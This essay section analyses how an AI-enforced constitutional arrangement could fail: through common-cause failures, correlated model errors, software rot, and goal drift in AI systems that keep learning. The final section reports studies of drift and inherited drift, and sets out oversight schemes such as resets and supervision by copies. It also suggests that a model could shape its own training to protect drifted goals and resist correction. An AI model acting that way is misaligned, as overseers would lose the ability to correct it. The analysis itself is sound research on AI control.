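A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A flood might reach every pump in a basement, or a mistake in a manual might lead mechanics to fit the same seal wrongly on every engine. Such failures are the main objection to using copies to secure an AI-enforced arrangement, because the long lifespans in the earlier table hold only if the copies fail independently.

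### The beta factor

Nuclear power plants rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators to prevent accidents, so their engineers must estimate how often duplicates fail together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC reports that when inspectors find a deficiency at a plant, the increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

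The simplest estimate uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. If each of n copies fails at a rate of a per year, shared failures occur at a rate of βa, and each copy fails on its own at a rate of (1 − β)a. With a repair rate of r, the hazard rate for losing all the copies is

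h ≈ βa + n · ((1 − β)a)ⁿ / rⁿ⁻¹.

The second term is the formula for independent copies, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The first term doesn't contain n. The table shows the result for copies that fail once in ten years on average and take a week to replace.

| Copies | Expected life if all failures are independent | Expected life if 1% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
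| 2 | 2,600 years | 730 years |
| 3 | 0.9 million years | 999 years |
| 4 | 350 million years | 1,000 years |

If 1% of failures hit every copy at once, adding a fourth copy adds about one year to the average time before the system loses every copy. That loss happens about once in 1,000 years, whether the system has four copies or four thousand. A hazard rate of one in a hundred million per year would require that no more than one failure in ten million be shared.

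The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured β for an arrangement of this kind. The model is also somewhat pessimistic, because a real event may disable only two copies out of four. Nuclear risk models usually allow for this by estimating a separate probability for each number of failed components. An event can also stop every copy without destroying any, as a worldwide power cut would, and the arrangement then ends only if nobody can restore it.

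In Forethought's paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action could destroy every copy of the stored information. They accept that errors are independent only on a small scale, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once. But distance protects copies only from local events. Copies on different continents can still have the same design, software and maintenance crew, so a mistake in the design or software, or by the crew, could damage every copy without a natural catastrophe or an intentional attack.

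### Separately written programs

Exact copies of a program share every defect in its design. Engineers have tried to get around this by having several teams independently write programs for the same task, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs were run on a million random cases.

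Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The programmers came from two universities, but the shared faults appeared at both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently get the same parts wrong.

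A few hard cases can greatly increase the number of joint failures. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million cases. Now suppose all their failures fall among the hardest 1% of cases, where each program has a 10% chance of failing. They then fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They gave the original specification to coding systems based on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of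 a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed 419 times per million, probably because at least two of their members had the same error.

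### Mistakes shared by AI models

The AI systems that run an arrangement could also decide questions by majority vote. Forethought suggests such votes among many systems with slightly different backgrounds, to protect against random changes in their goals. The protection depends on how independent their judgements are. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found strongly correlated errors among language models, even between models from different companies.

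*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

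Specialised questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

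Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k voters have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

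Voting among correlated models is often little better than using the best one, and it can be worse. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

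Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size. This is discouraging because a second opinion would be needed mainly in unusual situations.

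If every system makes the same mistake, no vote can correct it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Chen explains the excess with a formula that resembles the beta-factor model. If a share π of problems defeats every model, and each model otherwise fails independently with probability α, the chance that all m models fail is

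π + (1 − π) · αᵐ.

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves π unchanged. The estimate is rough because it comes from 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would look the same as a shared error. The result also depends on the type of question. When the models could choose from a list of answers, no question in a set of 130 science questions was missed by every model. When Chen removed the lists from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

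These studies measure wrong answers to test questions, which are much less serious than the failure of an arrangement, and they mostly compare different models. Copies of one AI share both training and design, so their errors would probably overlap even more. A vote among the copies would protect against random damage to a few of them, but not against a flaw in what the original had learned.

### A faulty update

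Maintenance can itself cause many copies to fail at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to help its software recognise new attacks. The update required 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

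CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand on each machine. The machines were in many countries and belonged to thousands of organisations, and their hardware was undamaged. They failed together because the same supplier could change the software on all of them.

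Security companies have good reason to release updates quickly, since a new attack can spread within hours. But when a repair can reach every copy in minutes, so can a mistake. Suppose a system sends one update a day to all its copies, and one update in a million has a fatal flaw that the tests miss. The hazard rate from updates alone is then about one in 2,700 per year.

### A broken assumption

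Copies can also fail together while every part works as designed, if the design relies on a false assumption. The sites of an AI-enforced arrangement would need to check that orders and updates were genuine, which computers do with digital signatures. A signature scheme is secure only while nobody knows a practical way to forge signatures, and cryptographers usually can't prove that no such way exists.

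HAWK was a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its international design team included researchers from Leiden and from Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

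In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving a strength of 128 bits makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

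Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage. If every site in an arrangement had relied on a scheme with a similar or worse weakness, an attacker might have been able to send all of them a forged update, and more copies would only have given the attacker more targets. The case also shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that a scheme is secure. The risk that someone will discover a weakness depends on how well people and machines can search for one, so an advance in AI can raise that risk for many schemes at once, including schemes that have been safe for decades.

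Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this kind of risk. When they discuss how opponents might bring about worldwide destruction, they write that their "main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity". They think some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power were sufficiently centralised, but not in a more decentralised world. The beta-factor model also understates the danger from an attacker, because it treats shared failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate. An attacker looks for a weakness that all the copies share and can wait for the worst moment to use it.

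### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against faulty maintenance is to update a few copies first and wait before updating the rest. CrowdStrike began doing this after the outage. Before then, its customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not this type of update. A trial on a few machines would have revealed the 2024 fault, which crashed computers almost immediately, but would not reveal a fault that stayed dormant until a certain date or a rare emergency. When an update fixes a known security hole, waiting also gives attackers more time to exploit it on the remaining machines.

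If a bad update gets through, operators can roll the copies back to an earlier version, as long as that version was sound and somebody can still load it. But rolling back doesn't help once attackers know how to forge a signature, because the earlier version will accept the forgery too.

Offline copies are out of reach of both hackers and bad updates, but they are harder to check. If each copy fails once in ten years on average and operators check them all once a year, they would need eight copies to keep the hazard rate from independent failures below one in a hundred million per year. With connected copies, they would need only four if they replaced failed ones within a week. Every check also gives someone access to the copy, so it would be safer for different teams to check different copies at different times. An offline copy can preserve a constitution but can't enforce it, so opponents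 could take power before anyone restored the system.

To reduce the share of common-cause failures from 1% to one in ten million, a set of defences would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of them. Three defences that each missed one failure in 50 would together miss one in 125,000, but only if they failed independently. They might not, because a hacker who controlled the system for approving updates might be able to defeat both the staged release and the rollback.

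None of these measures corrects a flaw in the original AI, so the founders might also want systems with different designs. Variety is fairly easy to add where everyone agrees on the correct result. Sites can use different chips and operating systems and require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

Variety causes more problems among the AI systems that interpret a constitution, because they may disagree about what they are supposed to preserve. Suppose the constitution guarantees every adult a vote, and people later make digital copies of their minds. One AI might count each copy as an adult while another counted none, without either of them malfunctioning. Operators can suspect damage when identical systems with the same information disagree, but when the systems have different designs, the cause could be either damage or an ambiguity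 in the constitution, and there is no longer a single original to check against.

Forethought warns that if different parts of an institution hold separate values, those values could diverge slightly and perhaps lead to conflict that causes much bigger problems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore lean towards having one central source interpret complex goals for the other systems to follow. They recognise that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest using several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. This would catch some errors, but interpreters who have to reach agreement also influence one another. They are also likely to share more errors if the founders make them more alike to avoid conflict.

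## Decay caused by repeated adaptation

A system could replace every worn part, keep plenty of independent copies and still become harder to run with age, because people and AI systems keep changing it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls this kind of ageing "rot". In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he writes that a system that adapts to its circumstances tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt again.

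### Hanson's hypothesis

Imagine a pension office whose programmers wrote its software when everybody retired at 65. Rot would set in by these steps:

1. The world changes, and somebody changes the system to fit. Parliament allows people to retire in stages, so the programmers add an exception to the code that calculates payments.
2. The change adds a dependency. The payment code now needs each person's working hours, which only the tax code used before.
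3. Later changes cost more. Anyone who alters the way the tax code records hours must now check the pension payments too.
4. After many such rounds, a new system costs less than another change to the old one, and the office replaces it.

Replacing parts doesn't fix this decay, because the damage is in the connections between parts. If the office installs a perfect copy of the program on new computers, the copy has all the same dependencies. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson contrasts such systems with cars and buildings, which owners can keep in nearly original condition for as long as they are willing to pay. A worn brake pad can be replaced on its own, but the changes from adapting a firm or a program are rarely confined to one replaceable part.

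Programmers can also refactor a program, reorganising its code without changing what it does. Hanson accepts that this slows rot and that some designers report having stopped it. But he thinks most of their systems were small and simple, had a stable environment or took enormous effort to redesign. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that maintainers don't refactor more because they concentrate on the next bug or feature, while people who start afresh design for the whole program.

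Even slow decay matters over long periods if it compounds. In the table, each change is assumed to raise the cost of the next by a fixed percentage.

| Rise in cost with each change | Cost after 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | After 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 times the original | 21,000 times | more than 10⁴³ times |
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 0.01% | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |

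If a system needed one change a year for a million years, the cost of a change would stay below twice the original only if each change raised the cost of the next by less than 0.00007%.

The work each change requires doesn't have to compound, however. Suppose each change adds ten dependencies, and refactoring then removes 1% of all the dependencies in the system, old and new. The total levels off at about 1,000. Kijima's two models of repair differ in whether repairs can undo old wear as well as recent wear, and virtual age stays low only if they can. Hanson's hypothesis implies that in a large system, the old dependencies take too much work to remove.

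### From law and empires to world government

Hanson applies the idea beyond software in *Will World Government Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias. He argues that legal systems also become more complex, interdependent and resistant to change. They too can be simplified. For example, the emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, but they grow more slowly, which Hanson counts as rot. He also points to the rise and fall of empires, and later added the study of ageing premodern states as further evidence.

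These examples are weaker evidence than the software case. An old firm may grow slowly because it has already reached most of its possible customers. Records show that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged, but not that accumulated adaptations caused the increase.

Hanson also looks at systems that improve with age, such as life on Earth and industries with many competing firms. These systems keep accumulating innovations even though individual animals and firms decay, and newcomers displace old members. Some generalist species also seem to have kept their ability to adapt over vast periods. Hanson reasons that if every species had rotted, life would have become less and less able to cope with change and eventually died out. He concludes that anything that lasts for eons must have some level that doesn't rot. He suspects that protection against rot required large sacrifices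 during evolution, because otherwise it would probably have spread to individual bodies as well.

Hanson leaves open whether a world government would behave like a competitive industry or like a single ageing firm, and asks whether keeping it very simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. His examples give reason for concern, because they mostly depend on newcomers replacing old systems, and a world government would have no rival to replace it. He also expects that with less outside competition, politicians would be freer to fight over spoils and entrench themselves.

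### Lehman's laws and Parnas's two causes

Software engineers were studying this problem decades before Hanson wrote about it. In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady examined how an IBM operating system had grown, and Lehman formulated laws of software evolution that eventually numbered eight. The laws apply to programs that people use in a changing world, such as the pension software, but not to a program that solves a fixed mathematical problem.

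According to the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. According to the law of increasing complexity, the program grows more complex as they adapt it, unless somebody works to prevent this. Under later laws, the program must also keep gaining functions to satisfy its users, and its quality will seem to decline unless its maintainers rigorously adapt it to its surroundings. These laws are generalisations from the histories of particular programs. The complexity law allows that work can prevent the growth in complexity, but Hanson considers that work too expensive to rely on.

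David Parnas, another pioneer of software engineering, described two causes of software ageing in *Software Aging* (1994). One is "lack of movement", when owners fail to update a program as needs change. The other is "ignorant surgery", when people who don't understand the original design change the program. Their changes break the design's rules, so later maintainers have to understand both the original rules and the exceptions. Owners can prevent this damage by banning all changes, but their program will still age as needs change.

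### Linux as a counterexample

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed Hanson's hypothesis by pointing to old programs that had become more flexible through constant change. One was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the internet. It had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers. Another was the Apache web server, whose name is a pun on "a patched server". Lemire mainly credited modularity. When a phone has no sound, for example, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, so programmers don't have to search millions of other lines. He saw no reason why an AI couldn't keep learning almost forever.

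Hanson replied about a year later by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. In his view, Lemire's examples grew large and old because they kept their core architecture and added content to it. This works as long as the architecture suits the problem. Lemire had mentioned that some companies were replacing Oracle's database software, which was not originally designed to run on thousands of cloud servers. Hanson saw this as an architecture that no longer suited the problem.

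Linux shows that a good architecture can absorb an enormous number of changes over decades. But Hanson's reply makes his hypothesis hard to test, because any program's survival can be explained by saying its architecture must still have been suitable. Lemire asked for a measure of "software age" that would show heavily modified programs deteriorating faster than others.

In *Atrophy in Aging Systems*, Tiwana and Safadi (2024) analysed 1,354 software systems that went through 19 million changes over 25 years. They found that the systems deteriorated in ways that slowed further development, made bugs more likely and drove developers away. Small increases in modularity slowed the decline, but less effectively as a system aged. They advise organisations to plan for eventual replacement. The loss of developers might also have caused some of the deterioration, since neglected programs deteriorate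 too.

Slowing the decline can still save a lot of money. If a rewrite costs as much as 200 changes to a new system, and each change makes the next 1% more expensive, the cheapest policy is to rewrite after about 130 changes. If better modularity halves the increase to 0.5%, the cheapest policy is to rewrite after about 200.

### Decline without inner decay

A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that Hanson was confusing two processes. A body ages because it doesn't stay as it was at 25, while a firm or an empire may decline without any inner decay, because it stays the same as the world changes. A reply, apparently from Hanson, insisted that there is also a "third kind" of rot, in which repeated attempts to adapt make a system fragile.

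One could distinguish between these explanations by adapting an old system and a newly designed one to the same new task. If the old system had merely fallen behind, a reasonable amount of work would bring it up to date, but if it had decayed, adapting it would take far more work than adapting the new one. Most historical examples don't allow this comparison. For instance, nobody knows how much work it would have taken to reform the late Roman Empire.

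Owners also abandon systems that still work. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, a retired chemical engineer described spending about ten years running ALL-IN-1, an office system from the computer company DEC, for part of the chemical company DuPont. The hardware, the operating system and many of the users changed during that time, but the product kept working because somebody paid to maintain it. Then DEC stopped investing in it, and his users had to move to Lotus Notes.

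*Why Don't Systems Die?* (Mallampalli and Karahanna, 2017) notes that many organisations keep spending money on obsolete systems despite better alternatives, so a system's lifespan is a poor measure of rot. An AI-enforced arrangement with a guaranteed budget would be safe from abandonment but might continue long after it had become too rigid to do its job well.

### Hanson and Karnofsky on long-run stability

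Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on his blog Cold Takes that this century's technology could lead to very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Hanson objected that competition between societies would keep the world changing.

In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky replied that technology could remove most other sources of change. Like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, he thinks ending ageing would remove the problem of succession. If people lived as minds running on computers, governments could also monitor everything in their virtual environment and reset it whenever a key feature changed. Governments could prevent most natural disruptions and might eventually find little left to improve.

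Karnofsky conceded that competition is harder to remove, but gave three ways in which it could end. Whoever first developed AI that automates science might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months. The major powers might divide the galaxy by agreement, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. He added that even endless competition could have predictable results, because the most productive and aggressive beings would probably take over. He was "far from confident" in this reasoning.

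His list of sources of change doesn't include rot. Without competition, a dominant society would have less need to adapt, so it would accumulate fewer dependencies. But no rival would replace it if it became rigid, and its rulers would have less reason to fund refactoring. Hanson thinks people who imagine a superintelligent mind ruling the universe forever haven't taken rot seriously enough.

### AI systems as maintainers

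AI maintainers could reduce both causes Parnas described. They may be cheap enough for owners to update programs they now neglect. An AI that reads a whole program before changing it, or consults a stored copy of the program's designer, should also do less damage through ignorance. If AI made rewriting cheap too, owners could replace systems before rot became serious. The studies of AI-written code from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on how far AI has had these effects.

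*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, a coding agent had to add features to its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent first wrote a tool that searched Python files and later had to make it handle other programming languages. An agent that had built assumptions about Python into the whole program then needed to rewrite many parts of it.

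The team measured how much of the code's complexity had collected in a few overgrown functions, the blocks of code that each do one job. They weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 Python projects that human programmers had worked on. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. In one run, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages.

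Between the first stage and the last, the success rate on core features fell from 65% to 36%, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. This fits Hanson's claim that later changes cost more, although the later stages may simply have been harder.

Telling the agents to avoid common bad habits helped at the start. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the level of the human projects. But the share of stages at which the program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and for most models the code still deteriorated from stage to stage. The study doesn't show what a careful AI maintainer could achieve, because the instructions didn't set aside any rounds for refactoring. Stronger models have also come out since GPT-5.5, the newest in the study.

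*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled within ten months. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

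This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against gradual decay. Developers usually undo a change because it has visibly broken something, whereas a new dependency can make the program harder to modify five years later without breaking anything at first. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. The share of changes that a human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%.

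When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The difference could be because AI maintainers also struggle with accumulated dependencies, or because the newer collections used more modern technology.

Other studies that He and colleagues review have mixed results. Some found that AI-written code adds complexity and technical debt, shortcuts that make later work harder. But in a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. None of these studies followed a program that AI systems maintained alone for decades, which is the case that matters for an AI-enforced arrangement.

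### Freezing or adapting

Founders could prevent decay by forbidding all changes to their arrangement, but it would then be unable to respond to anything new. They could instead freeze only a small core. In Urbit, an experimental computing system, each layer of software has a version number that counts down toward zero with every change, so the lowest layers are expected to become almost permanently fixed. A constitution could similarly fix a few features and let everything else adapt. This fails if the world changes in a way that requires a different core.

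Some communities with fixed rules deal with this by splitting. A commenter on Overcoming Bias cites the Amish, whose congregations divide instead of amending their rules, and Bitcoin, which split into two currencies. An arrangement that governs the whole world can't split without creating a rival.

It could, however, restore its AI systems from stored originals, which would remove any rot they had accumulated. Hanson similarly expects emulated human brains to become fragile after a few centuries of experience and to need replacing with fresh scans of young people. But a restored original, like the reloaded AGI in MacAskill's design, would first have to catch up on recent history, which could influence its goals.

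Alternatively, the arrangement could have its AI systems redesign the whole enforcement system from time to time. Under the definition of institutional failure above, this is harmless if the protected features survive. But if a redesign happens every 200 years and each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a protected feature, redesigns alone create a hazard rate of five in a million per year, 500 times the target for lasting a million years.

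Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for a more drastic choice, in which the rulers halt economic growth and new technology. Both of Parnas's causes would then be much weaker. With no new machines or weapons, the arrangement would rarely become outdated, so nobody would need to risk damaging it with changes.

The rulers still couldn't stop diseases from evolving or mines from running out, and over a million years the climate would probably pass through several ice ages. If such events forced one change per century instead of one per year, the arrangement would go through 10,000 changes in a million years. The cost of a change would then stay below twice the original cost if each change raised it by less than 0.007%. This limit is a hundred times looser than the one for yearly changes, though still demanding.

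The timing of the rulers' halt would also matter. Karnofsky expects very advanced technology to make natural disruptions extremely rare, so a society that halted after developing it would have little left to adapt to. A society that halted earlier would have only its existing tools to fight a new disease.

A society that rarely changed might also lose its ability to change and not notice, just as a crew may not notice a broken fire alarm. If a disease appeared that existing medicine couldn't treat, the rulers would have to accept the deaths or restart research, and new discoveries could bring back the pressure to adapt.

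## Changes in the goals of AI systems that keep learning

An AI system's goals can change even if every stored bit is intact and every computation is correct. Error correction keeps a program running as its engineers wrote it, but engineers design learning programs to change with experience. Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals that its designers did not intend. It is the main reason to doubt the second premise of Forethought's argument, that people could build AI systems that pursue a chosen set of values and keep them from drifting.

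The systems that enforce a constitution have to keep learning to recognise weapons, companies and crimes that didn't exist when engineers trained them. How much this learning endangers their goals depends on how they hold those goals.

### Three kinds of goal

Some programs store their goal separately from what they learn. A chess program, for example, can learn better openings without changing the code that defines checkmate. If an AGI worked like this, its developers could avoid most of the problem by storing the goal in a separate file, protecting it with error correction and letting the rest of the system learn freely.

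In other systems, the goal is spread through everything they have learned. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and they can change with hunger, age, social pressure or a new argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people change this way because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove these causes of change. But the AI would still have to respond to new information, and if its goals were mixed with its knowledge, nobody could be sure that a new fact would not change them.

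The third case is a goal stated in concepts whose meaning shifts. Suppose a rule protects "fish", and the people who wrote it counted whales as fish. An AI that enforces the rule later learns that whales are mammals. It could keep protecting whales, as the rule's writers intended, or stop, because it no longer classes them as fish. The stored text of the rule has not changed. AI researchers call this problem an ontological crisis. It can also affect a goal kept in a separate file, because the goal still depends on concepts that the rest of the system learns.

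### Goal drift in experiments

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in four language models that acted as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable competitors, but never an order to change its goal. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

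All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profits. The drift was much smaller when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel.

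In another version, agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as raising money, and then return to their main one. The longer they had pursued the temporary goal, the worse they were at switching back. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly copy the patterns in their own record as it grows. An AI police force that spent decades enforcing emergency measures might similarly treat them as its purpose.

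The models in this experiment got their goals from written instructions, not from training. Their weights did not change as their goals drifted, so starting a new session would have undone the drift. An AGI trained to enforce a constitution might drift less often, because training can instil a goal more deeply than an instruction does, but the drift would be harder to undo if the AGI's weights changed as it learned.

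Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents in a similar simulation mostly kept to their goal of maximising a hedge fund's profits. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from that goal, they often continued its drift.

Drift can also pass between models through training data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and other researchers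 found it in a model from Google.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of all the model's weights. If that is right, founders could avoid the problem by training their systems differently. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models, so this explanation is hard to check for the models that showed the effect most reliably. Until the cause is clear, founders who trained new systems on the output of old ones couldn't rule out inherited drift by reading the training data.

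A model might also influence its successors deliberately. If it understood that its behavior during training would shape future models, it could behave so as to protect its current goals. Founders might welcome this in a system with the right goals, but a system whose goals had drifted could use the same reasoning to resist correction.

### Resets and briefings

The simplest remedy that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose is to reset each system often to a tested state, which limits how long a drifted system can act. Suppose each system's goals shift at random once in a hundred years on average, and operators reset every system once a week. A shift then lasts half a week on average, so each system spends about one ten-thousandth of its time in a drifted state. Among a million systems, about a hundred would be drifted at any moment, compared with about 5,000 if the resets were yearly. If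 drift becomes more likely as a system gains experience, resets also make shifts rarer.

Some work, however, such as designing a power station, takes longer than a week, and a system that forgot everything weekly would never finish it. For such tasks, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervision by copies that have spent much less time on the subject and must approve each new design. The supervisors would check whether the working systems could predict what a central group of interpreters would say about the constitution, and whether they wanted to act on it, but the working systems wouldn't need to fully understand the constitution themselves. The first check is fairly easy because the supervisors can ask the interpreters for the correct answer.

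Every reset system needs a briefing on what happened before the reset, and the obvious choice is to have its predecessor write it. *Inherited Goal Drift* shows why this is dangerous. The recent agents in the study were newly started and had resisted direct pressure, but they drifted from their goals when given a drifted agent's record. Operators could have a different system write the briefing, or limit it to facts that others can check. Either would lose some of what the predecessor had learned.

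### An unforeseen technology

The hardest briefing is the one the original AGI needs when the arrangement reloads it to interpret the constitution. Suppose the constitution forbids the police to search a home without a court order. Three centuries later, engineers build a sensor that reconstructs conversations inside a house from vibrations in the street. The police want to use it without court orders, arguing that no officer enters the house. The original AGI has to decide whether using the sensor is a search.

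The AGI first has to learn what the sensor does, and somebody has to choose which facts to tell it and in what order. One copy gets an accurate briefing that starts with the hundreds of murders the sensor has prevented, and rules that listening from a public street is not a search. Another copy rules that it is a search, after a briefing that is also accurate but starts with the fact that the police can read a transcript of any family's dinner conversation.

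Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe three grounds for suspecting drift, and each can be applied to this case:

- A ruling might contradict values that the founders stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. Neither ruling does, because the constitution doesn't mention vibrations.
- A less informed copy might hear a short, accurate summary of the ruling and be confident that it breaks a rule it never wanted broken. Here the result depends on the summary. "The police may measure vibrations in the street" sounds harmless, while "the police may listen to any home" does not.
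- The ruling might depend on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. This is true of both rulings, so the arrangement shouldn't rely on either.

Their remedy is to brief many copies in different ways, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the case. If nearly all the copies then agree, however they were briefed, the ruling is best described as interpretation, since the founders had no opinion about the sensor for the AGI to drift away from. If the copies remain divided, the original doesn't contain an answer. The arrangement could then default to an option that is safe but not ideal, such as requiring court orders for the sensor, or, if the constitution allows it, let voters decide.

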